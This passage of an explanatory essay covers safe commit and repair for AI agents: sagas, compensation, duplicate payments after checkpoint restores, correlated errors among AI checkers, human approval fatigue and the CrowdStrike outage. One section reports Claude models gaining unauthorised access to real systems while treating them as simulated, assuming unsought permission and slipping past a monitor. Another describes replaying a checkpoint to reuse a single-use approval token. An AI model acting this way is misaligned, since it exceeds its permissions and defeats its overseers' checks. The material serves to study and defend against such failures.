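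Atomix's check for changed data works better here because the freeze changes the supplier's entry. Atomix would abort the payment and make the agent start again from the new facts. In the researchers' tests with four agents working on the same orders, Atomix made no conflicting changes with the check on, but almost five per run with it removed.

Repeating a check just before the commit still leaves a short gap in which the facts can change. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) proposes closing it with fences, which prevent the relevant facts from changing until the commit is complete, and a receipt that the system saves in the same step. A fence can be much shorter than a lock held for the whole task. According to the paper, Atomix and Mnemosyne could both support the scheme with additions. The paper also draws on earlier work that requires permission to be recent and to cover the exact effect,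 as AP2 does for purchases with hashes and short expiry times.

All of these methods depend on somebody recording the new fact. Chang and Geng state that their guarantees do not cover whether the recorded facts match the physical world. If the supplier does not yet know that somebody has broken into its email, nobody freezes the entry, and the payment passes every later check as well.

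## What can be repaired after an action has taken effect?

Suppose the €40,000 payment passes every check, and two days later the company learns that the invoice was fraudulent. It is too late to abort the payment, so the company can only take further actions, such as asking for the money back. In the 1980s, database researchers worked out a way to organise such repairs, because some tasks ran too long for all their changes to be held back until the end.

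### Sagas

If a database transaction runs for hours, its locks make everyone else who needs the same records wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a task into shorter transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, which each commit and release their locks straight away. Each step that may need undoing has a compensating step, so C₁ offsets T₁, C₂ offsets T₂, and so on. The whole series is a saga, and the system guarantees one of two sequences:

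- **Every step succeeds:** T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ
- **The task stops after step j:** T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

If a program books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a hire car, it can cancel the hotel and then the flight. It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Two-phase commit would have kept both bookings provisional until the car was available, but only if the airline and the hotel supported it.

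Compensating for an action differs from restoring the earlier state because other people keep working in the meantime. Suppose an airline has sold 80 seats on a flight. The saga books one, making 81, and two other customers bring the total to 83. If the saga then fails, restoring the old count of 80 would erase the other customers' two sales. The compensating step should instead subtract one, leaving 82. The traveller whose booking was cancelled may still owe a cancellation fee.

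Garcia-Molina and Salem give firing a missile as an example of an action that may be impossible to undo. A designer with one irreversible step should usually put it last, because the last step needs no compensating step: once it succeeds, no later step can fail. Some tasks do not allow this order. For example, a supplier may want a deposit before it starts work.

Any step that has to follow the irreversible one should be one that will succeed after enough attempts, such as sending a confirmation email. After a crash, the system then finishes the remaining steps instead of cancelling the completed ones, which Garcia-Molina and Salem call forward recovery.

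### Sagas for AI agents

A developer writing an ordinary saga knows the steps in advance and can write a compensating action for each. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so something has to keep track of what it did and how to reverse it.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025), which preceded their Mnemosyne, gives part of this job to language models. It plans a task, pairs each operation with a compensating one, and records which operations depend on which. After a failure, it uses those dependencies to determine what to cancel. Separate validation agents check the plans.

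Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four models working alone on four problems from REALM-Bench, a planning benchmark. In one, friends on their way to a wedding learn at 1:00 p.m. that an accident has tripled travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan sent a driver to the airport at 1:05, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that loses track of completed actions cannot reliably compensate for them.

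Chang and Geng's study is weak evidence about compensation. They write that only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, but they also call the schedule from OpenAI's o1 feasible. They report worked examples instead of success rates, and their test problems involved planning but not cancelling real bookings.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi et al., 2026) moves more of the repair into ordinary code. RAC logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative tool, and as a last resort compensates for all completed calls in reverse order. It adds a summary of the repair to the agent's input so that the agent doesn't act as if cancelled bookings still existed. Developers can declare pairs such as "book flight" and "cancel flight", for example in a tool's MCP description; otherwise a language model has to work them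 out.

The researchers compared RAC with SagaLLM and with two agents built in LangGraph, a common agent framework. One of the LangGraph agents had extra instructions about recovery. All four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, SagaLLM scored 100% and RAC 99%, but the benchmark also counts handing the customer to a human as a success. RAC fully completed 99% of the tasks and SagaLLM only 2%.

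The researchers then added three problems with failures that the instructions did not mention, and ran each problem three times:

| Problem | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine breaks down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

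The flight problem tests compensation best, because the agent has to cancel two bookings that succeeded. When Perera and colleagues switched to the stronger GPT-5.4, RAC failed all three runs of the flight problem, while the plain agent now passed all three runs of the permanent breakdown. With so few runs, it is hard to say how much RAC helps. They also wrote the new problems themselves and had to rebuild part of SagaLLM because its published code did not work for them.

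More worryingly, RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it cannot find a compensation for it. It does this because raising an error for every such tool would block harmless operations like printing text. But RAC then handles an email that nobody can unsend like a database query, and the rollback skips it without a warning.

### STRATUS

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the University of Illinois, Tsinghua University and IBM that uses several agents to repair faults in cloud services. The system rejects any action it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

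STRATUS measures how badly the service is doing with a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

Here s is the state of the service, |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| is the number of broken service commitments, and |L| is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each counts. A repair attempt then goes as follows:

1. STRATUS records the current state and its score.
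2. An agent runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. If the new score is no higher than the old one, STRATUS keeps the changes.
4. Otherwise it reverses the recorded changes, starting with the latest.

In one of the paper's examples, the score rises from 12 to 18 during a repair but ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the result. In another, a faulty software image raises the score from 15 to 30, and STRATUS brings it back to 15. Users would still notice the temporary rise in both cases.

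The undo in STRATUS is closer to restoration than to compensation. Kubernetes, the platform STRATUS manages, runs services from a description of the desired state, so giving it the old description makes it rebuild the old arrangement.

Using GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark, compared with six for the best rival. It took about 812 seconds per problem, compared with 223, and cost about four times as much. On the 18 repair problems in a second benchmark, ITBench, it succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 9.2% for the benchmark's own agent. But in eight of those problems, STRATUS restarted failing components until the artificial fault disappeared. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work on real faults that persist.

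They also removed parts of STRATUS to see how much the undo contributed on AIOpsLab:

| Version | Problems solved, of 13 |
| --- | --- |
| One attempt only | 2 |
| More attempts, without undo | 3 |
| More attempts, with undo | 9 |

Additional attempts barely helped STRATUS unless it first undid the changes made by the failed ones. This is the best evidence here that undo makes agents more capable as well as safer.

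The guarantee depends on the undo being exact, which the STRATUS paper acknowledges is hard when an application has its own internal state or deals with outside systems. It also depends on the score reflecting any damage. If a repair damaged a rarely used archive without triggering an alert, the score would not rise and STRATUS would keep the change.

### A restored agent may pay twice

Agent frameworks often save checkpoints so that an agent can go back to an earlier point after a crash. This restores the agent's own records but does not undo anything it has done to the outside world.

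*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends $500 to Bob and then asks Bob's computer service to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent pays again and Bob ends up with $1,000.

An idempotency key should prevent a duplicate payment, but only if the second request carries the same key as the first. An ordinary program can save the key and resend it. A restored language model writes the request again and may generate a different key, in which case the bank treats the requests as two separate payments. Setting the model to give its most likely output does not fully solve this, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

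Zheng and colleagues tested checkpoint restoration using Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. The payment went through twice in all ten runs with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten runs without one. They also found reports of related problems, including resent emails and repeated charges, in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. None of the frameworks ensured that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

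Restoring a checkpoint can also revive a used approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of Alice's data by issuing a single-use token. After the agent has deleted the data, a dishonest employee restores the agent to a checkpoint from just before the deletion and tells it to delete Bob's data instead. The restored agent has the token and no record of using it. In the tests, the attack worked both times when the server checked only the token's signature, and failed every time when the server kept a list of used tokens.

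ACRFence, the proposed remedy, would log every irreversible tool call outside the agent. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If the call meant the same as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the old result without repeating the action. If the recipient or amount had changed, it would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues had not built ACRFence when they published, and they note that the second model could misjudge a call or be fooled. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes Crab, which similarly gives a restored agent saved responses so that it does not repeat completed actions.

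A simpler protection for invoices is to have the payment program, rather than the agent, create the idempotency key from the supplier's identity and the invoice number. The bank would then recognise a repeated request even if a restored agent worded it differently. If an invoice is paid in instalments, each instalment would need its own key.

The facts may also have changed since the checkpoint. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) therefore counts the agent's external context as a separate source of failure after a rollback. For example, a restored accounts agent might rely on an outdated bank balance.

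The opposite problem occurs when the company corrects its records but the agent keeps the bad information. If the agent has saved the fraudster's account number in its long-term memory, deleting that note may not be enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback should also cover anything derived from the bad record, including summaries and cached material, as well as other agents that used it. Otherwise the agent could send the next payment to the same account.

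### When compensation fails

A compensating step is a program, so it can fail too. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe one that tries to read a file that does not exist. Running it again would probably produce the same error, leaving the system unable either to finish the task or to cancel it. They suggest writing an alternative compensation in advance or asking a programmer to fix the fault. Because the saga holds no locks, other work can continue in the meantime.

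In RAC's published pseudocode, the program stops the rollback at the first failed compensation and produces a report for the user. If the hotel refuses a cancellation, for example, the program never tries to cancel the flight. It would be better to attempt every remaining compensation that does not depend on the failed one.

The fault that stopped the original task may also stop the repair. If a payment fails halfway because the bank's service has gone down, a cancellation sent to the same service will probably fail as well. A company should have another way to reach the bank, such as a phone line.

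Even when a compensation succeeds, other people may already have used the result it reverses. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* explains that it is unreasonable to hide the results of a long task for its whole duration. A saga's compensations cover only its own steps. If a saga changed an account number in a register, restoring the old number does not reverse a payment that a colleague has already sent to the new one, and somebody has to find every payment that used the wrong number.

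### After the €40,000 has left

Suppose the agent saved the new account number, paid the invoice and emailed a confirmation on Tuesday. On Thursday the real supplier calls to ask about its money. A saga would compensate for these steps in reverse order, first sending a correction email, then trying to recover the payment, and finally restoring the old account number.

Undoing the steps in reverse order would be a mistake here, because correcting the email would warn the fraudster, who could move the money before the bank acted. The company should call its bank first, freeze the supplier's entry in the register at the same time, and leave the email uncorrected. Reverse order accounts for the dependencies between steps but not for how quickly each loss is growing.

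The sending bank can make a recall request, which asks the receiving bank to return the money. Once the money is in the recipient's account, the receiving bank generally needs the recipient's consent or a legal ground to take it back. A fraudster is unlikely to consent, though the receiving bank may be able to freeze whatever is left. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest a stop-payment message as the compensation for a printed cheque, but that works only until someone cashes the cheque, and a fast bank transfer leaves much less time or none.

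If the fraudster has already moved €31,000 and the receiving bank freezes and returns the other €9,000, the company loses €31,000. It still owes the real supplier €40,000, so settling one invoice costs it €71,000 in total. Reimbursement or insurance might cover some of the loss. The company can't recover the staff time, and the fraudster still knows that the company's checks can fail.

An honest recipient makes repair much easier. If a restored agent had paid the real supplier twice, the supplier could return the second €40,000 or deduct it from later invoices. A payment to a dishonest recipient would look much the same in the bank records, so the company cannot tell in advance from a label on the payment tool how much of the money it could recover.

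### Does a reliable undo make agents careless?

One view is that agents can act more freely when their mistakes can be repaired well, because each mistake does less harm and fewer actions need approval beforehand. The results for STRATUS support this in cloud operations, where undo raised the number of solved problems from three to nine.

The opposing view is that people and agents take less care when they think they can undo a mistake. Some indirect evidence supports this too. STRATUS's first plan worked on only two of the 13 AIOpsLab problems, while the best rival solved six without any undo. The systems differ in other ways, so undo may not be the reason. But STRATUS retried at least once on more than 80% of the problems and at least five times on more than 30%. On a live service, unlike in a benchmark, each failed attempt could prolong an outage.

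SagaLLM showed a more extreme version of the problem when Perera and colleagues removed its limits. On one problem with a permanent breakdown, it replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped without solving it. If each compensation had cancelled a real booking, the fees alone could have exceeded the cost of the original failure. None of these experiments measured whether human supervisors monitor less closely when they trust that actions can be undone, which may matter more in practice.

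The case for giving agents more freedom is strongest where an action can be undone exactly and nobody outside has seen the change. It is weak for payments and messages, because repairing them depends on other people. Rollback is also uncommon. Ding and colleagues call it the rarest capability in the life cycle of the information that agents keep.

There is also little evidence from real use for reliability practices such as rollback. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that the evidence for them comes mainly from code repositories and test systems, with only one production study of agent applications. A company that gives its agents more freedom because it trusts the undo should therefore rehearse it regularly. It should also count how often the agents need the undo, as well as how often it works, because a rising number of successful undos would be an early sign of carelessness.

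## What evidence should an agent need before it commits?

A company needs good evidence before it releases a €40,000 payment that it may not be able to recover. A fuze requires two independent signs of launch, and the equivalent here would be two checks chosen so that no single lie or mistake could defeat both. An accounts department has several possible checks, but most depend on the same email.

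### Five checks on one invoice

Suppose that the email asking the company to change the supplier's bank details is fraudulent. Any of these five checks might stop the payment:

| Check | What it senses | Who could forge it | What it shares with the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's own confidence | The text the agent has read, including the email | Anyone who can email the company | The email |
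| A second AI model | Usually the same text, and perhaps the agent's explanation of it | The same people | The email, and probably much of its training |
| A manager's click | A summary on a screen | Anyone who can influence the summary | The email, if the agent based the summary on it |
| A matching purchase order | Whether the company ordered these goods at this price | Purchasing staff, or an outsider who copies a genuine invoice | Little, unless the agent can edit orders |
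| A call to the supplier on a number already on file | Whether the supplier recognises the new account | Someone who has changed the number on file, or who controls the supplier's phone line | The supplier register, if the number comes from there |

A fuze engineer would class the manager's click as an event because it can happen without anyone examining the invoice, just as a cable can come loose without a launch. The purchase order and the call are closer to environments because they are tied to the facts that make the payment correct. A company normally creates a purchase order only when it has decided to buy something, and this one existed before the fraudster wrote.

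Whoever phones the supplier to confirm the account should enter the result in the payment system themselves, and should take the phone number from a record that the agent cannot edit. A payment system that relied on the agent's report of the confirmation would have the same fault as the fuze in Lalbahadur's quiz, which relied on another computer's report of the acceleration.

The purchase order can't reveal a changed account number. A fraudster who has broken into the supplier's email can take a genuine invoice and alter only that number. The invoice will still match the order because the company really does owe €40,000, so the company depends entirely on the call to catch the fraud. The call, however, can't catch a dishonest supplier billing for goods that nobody ordered, because the supplier would confirm its own account. Although the two checks are independent, they guard against different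 frauds. For a second safeguard against a changed account number, the company would need another check on the account itself, such as a bank's confirmation that it is in the supplier's name, where banks offer one.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose two checks each miss one bad payment in 100. If the checks are independent, one bad payment in 10,000 gets past both (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

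Now suppose that 20% of each check's misses come from a shared cause, such as a convincing email that both checks rely on. That cause defeats both checks in 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 of cases. Each check also misses 0.008 of bad payments for reasons of its own, and those misses coincide in 0.008² = 0.000064 of cases. The joint rate is therefore:

0.2 × 0.01 + 0.008² = 0.002064

This is about one in 480, roughly 20 times worse than one in 10,000. The shared cause accounts for 97% of it, so adding more checks with the same weakness hardly helps:

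| Number of checks | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 20% of misses have a shared cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 480 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500 |

Reducing the shared part works much better than adding more checks. If it fell from 20% to 10% of each check's misses, two checks would together miss about one bad payment in 925, a rate that no number of checks could achieve at 20%.

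The calculation also overstates how well the checks work because it assumes bad payments arrive at random. A fraudster who learns that both checks read the email can write it to pass both, and the shared part could then approach 100%.

### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A second AI model is probably the cheapest check to add, so it matters how many errors the two models share. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices.

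Models from the same company agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and designs. A company that upgrades both its agent and its checking model may therefore get fewer errors, but a larger share of them could be common to both models.

More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement on legal questions, with models that got a question wrong choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote could not identify which one.

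These agreement rates do not carry over directly to approvals, which have only two possible answers. Two models that both wrongly approve a payment always give the same wrong answer. What matters there is how often they are wrong about the same payment, which is closer to what Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

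n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. With nine judges and a measured φ of 0.391, n is 2.18. Adding more similar judges cannot raise n above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is probably much less often than a manager who saw nine approvals would expect. Some of these errors may be defensible, because the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

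Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that a whole panel fails. Suppose three checks each judge four payments and get two wrong, and every pair of checks is wrong together on exactly one payment. If those shared errors fall on three different payments, at least one check is right about every payment. If they all fall on the same payment, all three checks are wrong about it and nothing stops it, even though the pairwise correlations are the same as in the first case.

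Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in real data. All 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, whereas a statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen also points out that if every model is wrong on the same 5.2% of problems, no vote among them can be right more than 94.8% of the time.

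Changing the method of checking may help more than changing the model. *Theoria* (2026) compared a method that examines each step of an argument with two AI judges that assess the argument as a whole. Fifteen problems caused an error in at least one of the three, but only two caused errors in all three. The sample is small, but the result fits the arithmetic above. For the invoice, an ordinary program that compares the account number with the one in the register would detect the change every time, whatever the email said.

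### When a model explains away the evidence

An agent may also misread the evidence because it is biased towards finishing its task. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

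In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. The researchers later showed the model's tool results, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. It could read the evidence correctly, but apparently not in the middle of a task when it was committed to a plan.

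The model's own confidence was a poor guide. In one replay, the researchers asked the model how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2% without learning anything new. Across the replays in which it admitted some chance of real harm, it went back to claiming certainty 56% of the time when asked the same question, and it stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

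Better evidence changed what the model wrote more than what it did. At one decision point, adding signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model noted that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. One unambiguous line stating that the target was on the public internet did stop it from continuing by its original route. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. An agent should therefore get the decisive facts just before the commit point, but even then the gate should not depend on how the agent reacts to them.

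The reasoning that misled the agent also misled a second check, so the two failures had a common cause. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, another AI model, on the record of the incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission because the company was reachable and had almost the same name as the fictional target in the exercise. When the researchers asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. An accounts agent could similarly treat a familiar supplier's name on an invoice as authority to pay.

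Newer models did better in simulated versions of the tests. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that the rates depend on how it built the simulation, and that a model is correct if it thinks these tests are simulated.

### Hiding the agent's explanation from the checker

One way to prevent an agent from persuading its checker is to hide the agent's arguments from the checker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews an agent's riskier actions in place of the user. This checker sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. An instruction planted in a web page or an email therefore cannot reach it directly. When the developers also gave the checker the hidden material, it became worse at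 catching agents that exceeded their instructions.

The drawback is that the checker cannot determine where a detail came from. It would receive the amount and account number for a €40,000 payment, but not the fact that the account number came from an email. The system would have to record the source separately, as Cordon does when it traces a message back to the data behind it.

This checker wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses the developers examined, it detected the danger but accepted what Anthropic calls "approval-shaped evidence". For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, "Please process the invoices" does not authorise an agent to change a supplier's bank details.

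Anthropic also tested the auto-mode checker on three of the cybersecurity incidents. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's. The last figure may be low because the checker was instructed not to block the intended activities of such exercises, and this incident looked like an ordinary exercise. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the checker does not help much if both start from the same false assumption.

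### What does a human approval prove?

Many systems leave the final decision to a person. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the rate alone does not show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan is easier to understand than a single command, and people have more reasons to send one back. Both may contribute to the difference.

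In one experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers, who did not know what the study was measuring, caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the auto-mode checker blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

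The published counts also show that combining the two checks would have helped little. The checker missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. If the testers' catches had been independent of the checker's, the testers would have caught about 16. Using both checks would have lowered the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0% with the checker alone to 10.4%.

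Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not protecting their own projects, and a finance manager may check a €40,000 payment more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Non-programmers in another study did better but still approved many unrequested actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds on all 18, about eight seconds each, and approved 40% of the seven unrequested actions.

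In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven of the unrequested actions, and participants then approved 46%. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the people who approved everything, but it approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached it. Participants in all three groups reported a high level of control.

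Some of these approvals may have been sensible. A traveller might be glad of $12 travel insurance they hadn't requested, and nobody's money was at risk. Still, the study suggests that reducing the number of prompts is not enough to make people examine the remaining ones more critically.

People also approve actions for reasons unrelated to the action itself. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a system should not treat them as a lasting preference. Time pressure also affected how closely people reviewed actions. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a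 command without its effect on the files.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks. This may be a better use of their attention, but an interruption cannot stop an action that takes full effect in one step.

A better approval screen could make a manager's approval stronger evidence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends restating what the user asked for, tying the review to the exact action, showing the combined consequence of several steps, and making claims checkable. A screen that reads "Approve payment of €40,000 to your regular supplier?" does almost none of this. A better one would state that the payment goes to an account the company has never used, that the account number came from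 an email received that morning, and that nobody has called the supplier. A manager who reads this may well call the supplier, which would provide much better evidence than clicking to approve.

### Most of the evidence is text

The comparison with fuzes is weakest on the quality of the evidence. Faking launch acceleration means pushing a munition hard for as long as a launch would. An agent mostly sees emails, documents, web pages, log entries and its own notes, which anyone who can write to the right place can fake with almost no effort. Fraudsters also study payment checks to learn how to pass them, whereas a warehouse accident could satisfy a fuze's conditions only by chance.

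Whether an agent's checks are independent therefore depends largely on who can alter the sources they read. A company can list the people and programs able to alter each source, and any that appear on two lists could make both checks wrong. Making these lists would expose a weakness in the call to the supplier. If the agent updated the supplier's phone number last month because of an earlier fraudulent email, the call will go to the fraudster. Digital signatures are harder to forge than ordinary text, but a fraudster who has taken over the supplier's systems may be able to sign as the supplier.

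Before releasing a payment to a changed account number, the company could require two pieces of evidence. Ordinary code would match the invoice to a purchase order that the agent can read but not edit. A member of staff would confirm the new account with the supplier, using a phone number that predates the request and that the agent has never been able to change. If either were missing, the payment would wait. The second AI model and the manager could still block the payment, but their approval could not replace the missing evidence. The company would then have some protection even if both wrongly approved every time, as fuze engineers assume software will. It would not need to call about every invoice, because most suppliers rarely change banks.

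Some evidence in software is closer to acceleration because it comes from measurement. A hosting provider can count how many requests a database has served in the past week, and an agent's belief that the database is unused doesn't affect the count. PocketOS's production database would have immediately failed such a test for disuse. An archive that nobody had opened for a year would pass, however valuable its contents, so the provider should also confirm that a separate copy exists before deleting anything.

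## How long should an agent wait, and how far should its first step reach?

Two good checks will sometimes both be wrong, so a company also has to limit the harm an action can do before anybody notices. A fuze does this through safe separation, staying unarmed until the munition is far enough from the crew. An agent's actions need limits on how soon an effect becomes final and on how many people, records or euros the first step can affect.

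The comparison is imperfect because a shell gets further from the crew every second, whether or not anybody is watching. Holding a fraudulent payment in a queue for six hours helps only if somebody uses that time to find the mistake.

### Ways to delay or limit an action

Some email programs hold each message for a few seconds after the user clicks "send". A person who immediately spots a wrong address can cancel the message in that time, but the delay does little for an agent's email if nobody is watching the screen. The hold would have to last until a colleague normally checks the outbox.

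Deletion with a retention period hides data immediately and erases it later. Railway, for example, now offers a 48-hour undo. The right period depends on how soon someone would notice the data was missing. A company that opens its tax archive once a year could discover the loss months after a 48-hour period ended. The only cost of keeping hidden data is usually storage, so the period can be long, but the agent must not have permission to end it early.

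Nobody can reverse a completed transfer on a blockchain, but a smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain and can hold funds, can delay a transfer before it happens. A contract with a time lock records each request publicly and waits a fixed period before carrying it out. During that period, anyone can read the request, and a designated person can cancel it if the contract allows. A time lock on large transfers might have saved Lobstar Wilde's $441,000 if someone had been monitoring the requests.

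Spending and rate limits cap what an agent can do in a given period, so the largest possible loss is roughly the limit multiplied by the time it takes to notice a problem. If an agent can pay at most €5,000 a day to accounts the company has never used, and the company notices a fraud after three days, the company loses at most about €15,000.

A company can also release a change to a small group first. CrowdStrike, a security company, adopted this method for its threat updates after a faulty one caused an outage in July 2024. People released that update, not an AI agent, but it shared a weakness with many tool calls because it took full effect everywhere in one step.

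### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's customers run the Falcon sensor, a program that detects attacks, on their computers. CrowdStrike already released new versions in stages, first to its own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent descriptions of new threats, which it calls Rapid Response Content, to all customers in one session. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2024), CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers testified that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and had not treated them as code, because they contained only configuration data.

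On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released an update at 04:09 UTC that made Windows crash, and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, which averages about 109,000 a minute over those 78 minutes. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services, and the outage disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency services.

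The update had passed CrowdStrike's checks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for this type of content, which listed 21 input fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm in testing or in earlier releases because the content accepted anything in the 21st field. The July update was the first to check that field for something specific, so the sensor tried to read a value that did not exist. Because this part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the whole machine crashed.

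CrowdStrike had relied on a stress test in March, four successful releases and a program called the Content Validator. The test and the releases never used the 21st field, and the validator was built on the false assumption that the sensor would supply it. The four successes therefore provided almost no evidence about the fifth release.

Holding the update for a day would probably not have helped, because the fault appeared only when a sensor ran the content. Running it on a single Windows test machine would very likely have revealed the fault. Waiting can help with a fraudulent invoice, because somebody can call the supplier and discover the fraud before the payment goes out.

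### Why withdrawal did not repair the machines

Withdrawing the update protected machines that connected after 05:27, and those that were still working downloaded the corrected file automatically. But a machine that had already crashed had to restart, connect to the internet and download the correction before it crashed again. The sensor loads early in the start-up process, so on some machines the faulty file caused another crash before the correction could arrive.

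Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage* told users to restart, more than once if necessary. If that failed, someone had to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, which could take up to 20 minutes on a call to the help desk. If one in ten of the 8.5 million machines had needed such a call, at 20 minutes each, the total would have been about 280,000 hours.

Microsoft's *KB5042429* describes a tool that automated the manual steps, but somebody still had to start each machine from separate boot media. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. The company had withdrawn the faulty update in 78 minutes, but recovery took much longer. According to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July, ten days after the update.

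### What staged release changes

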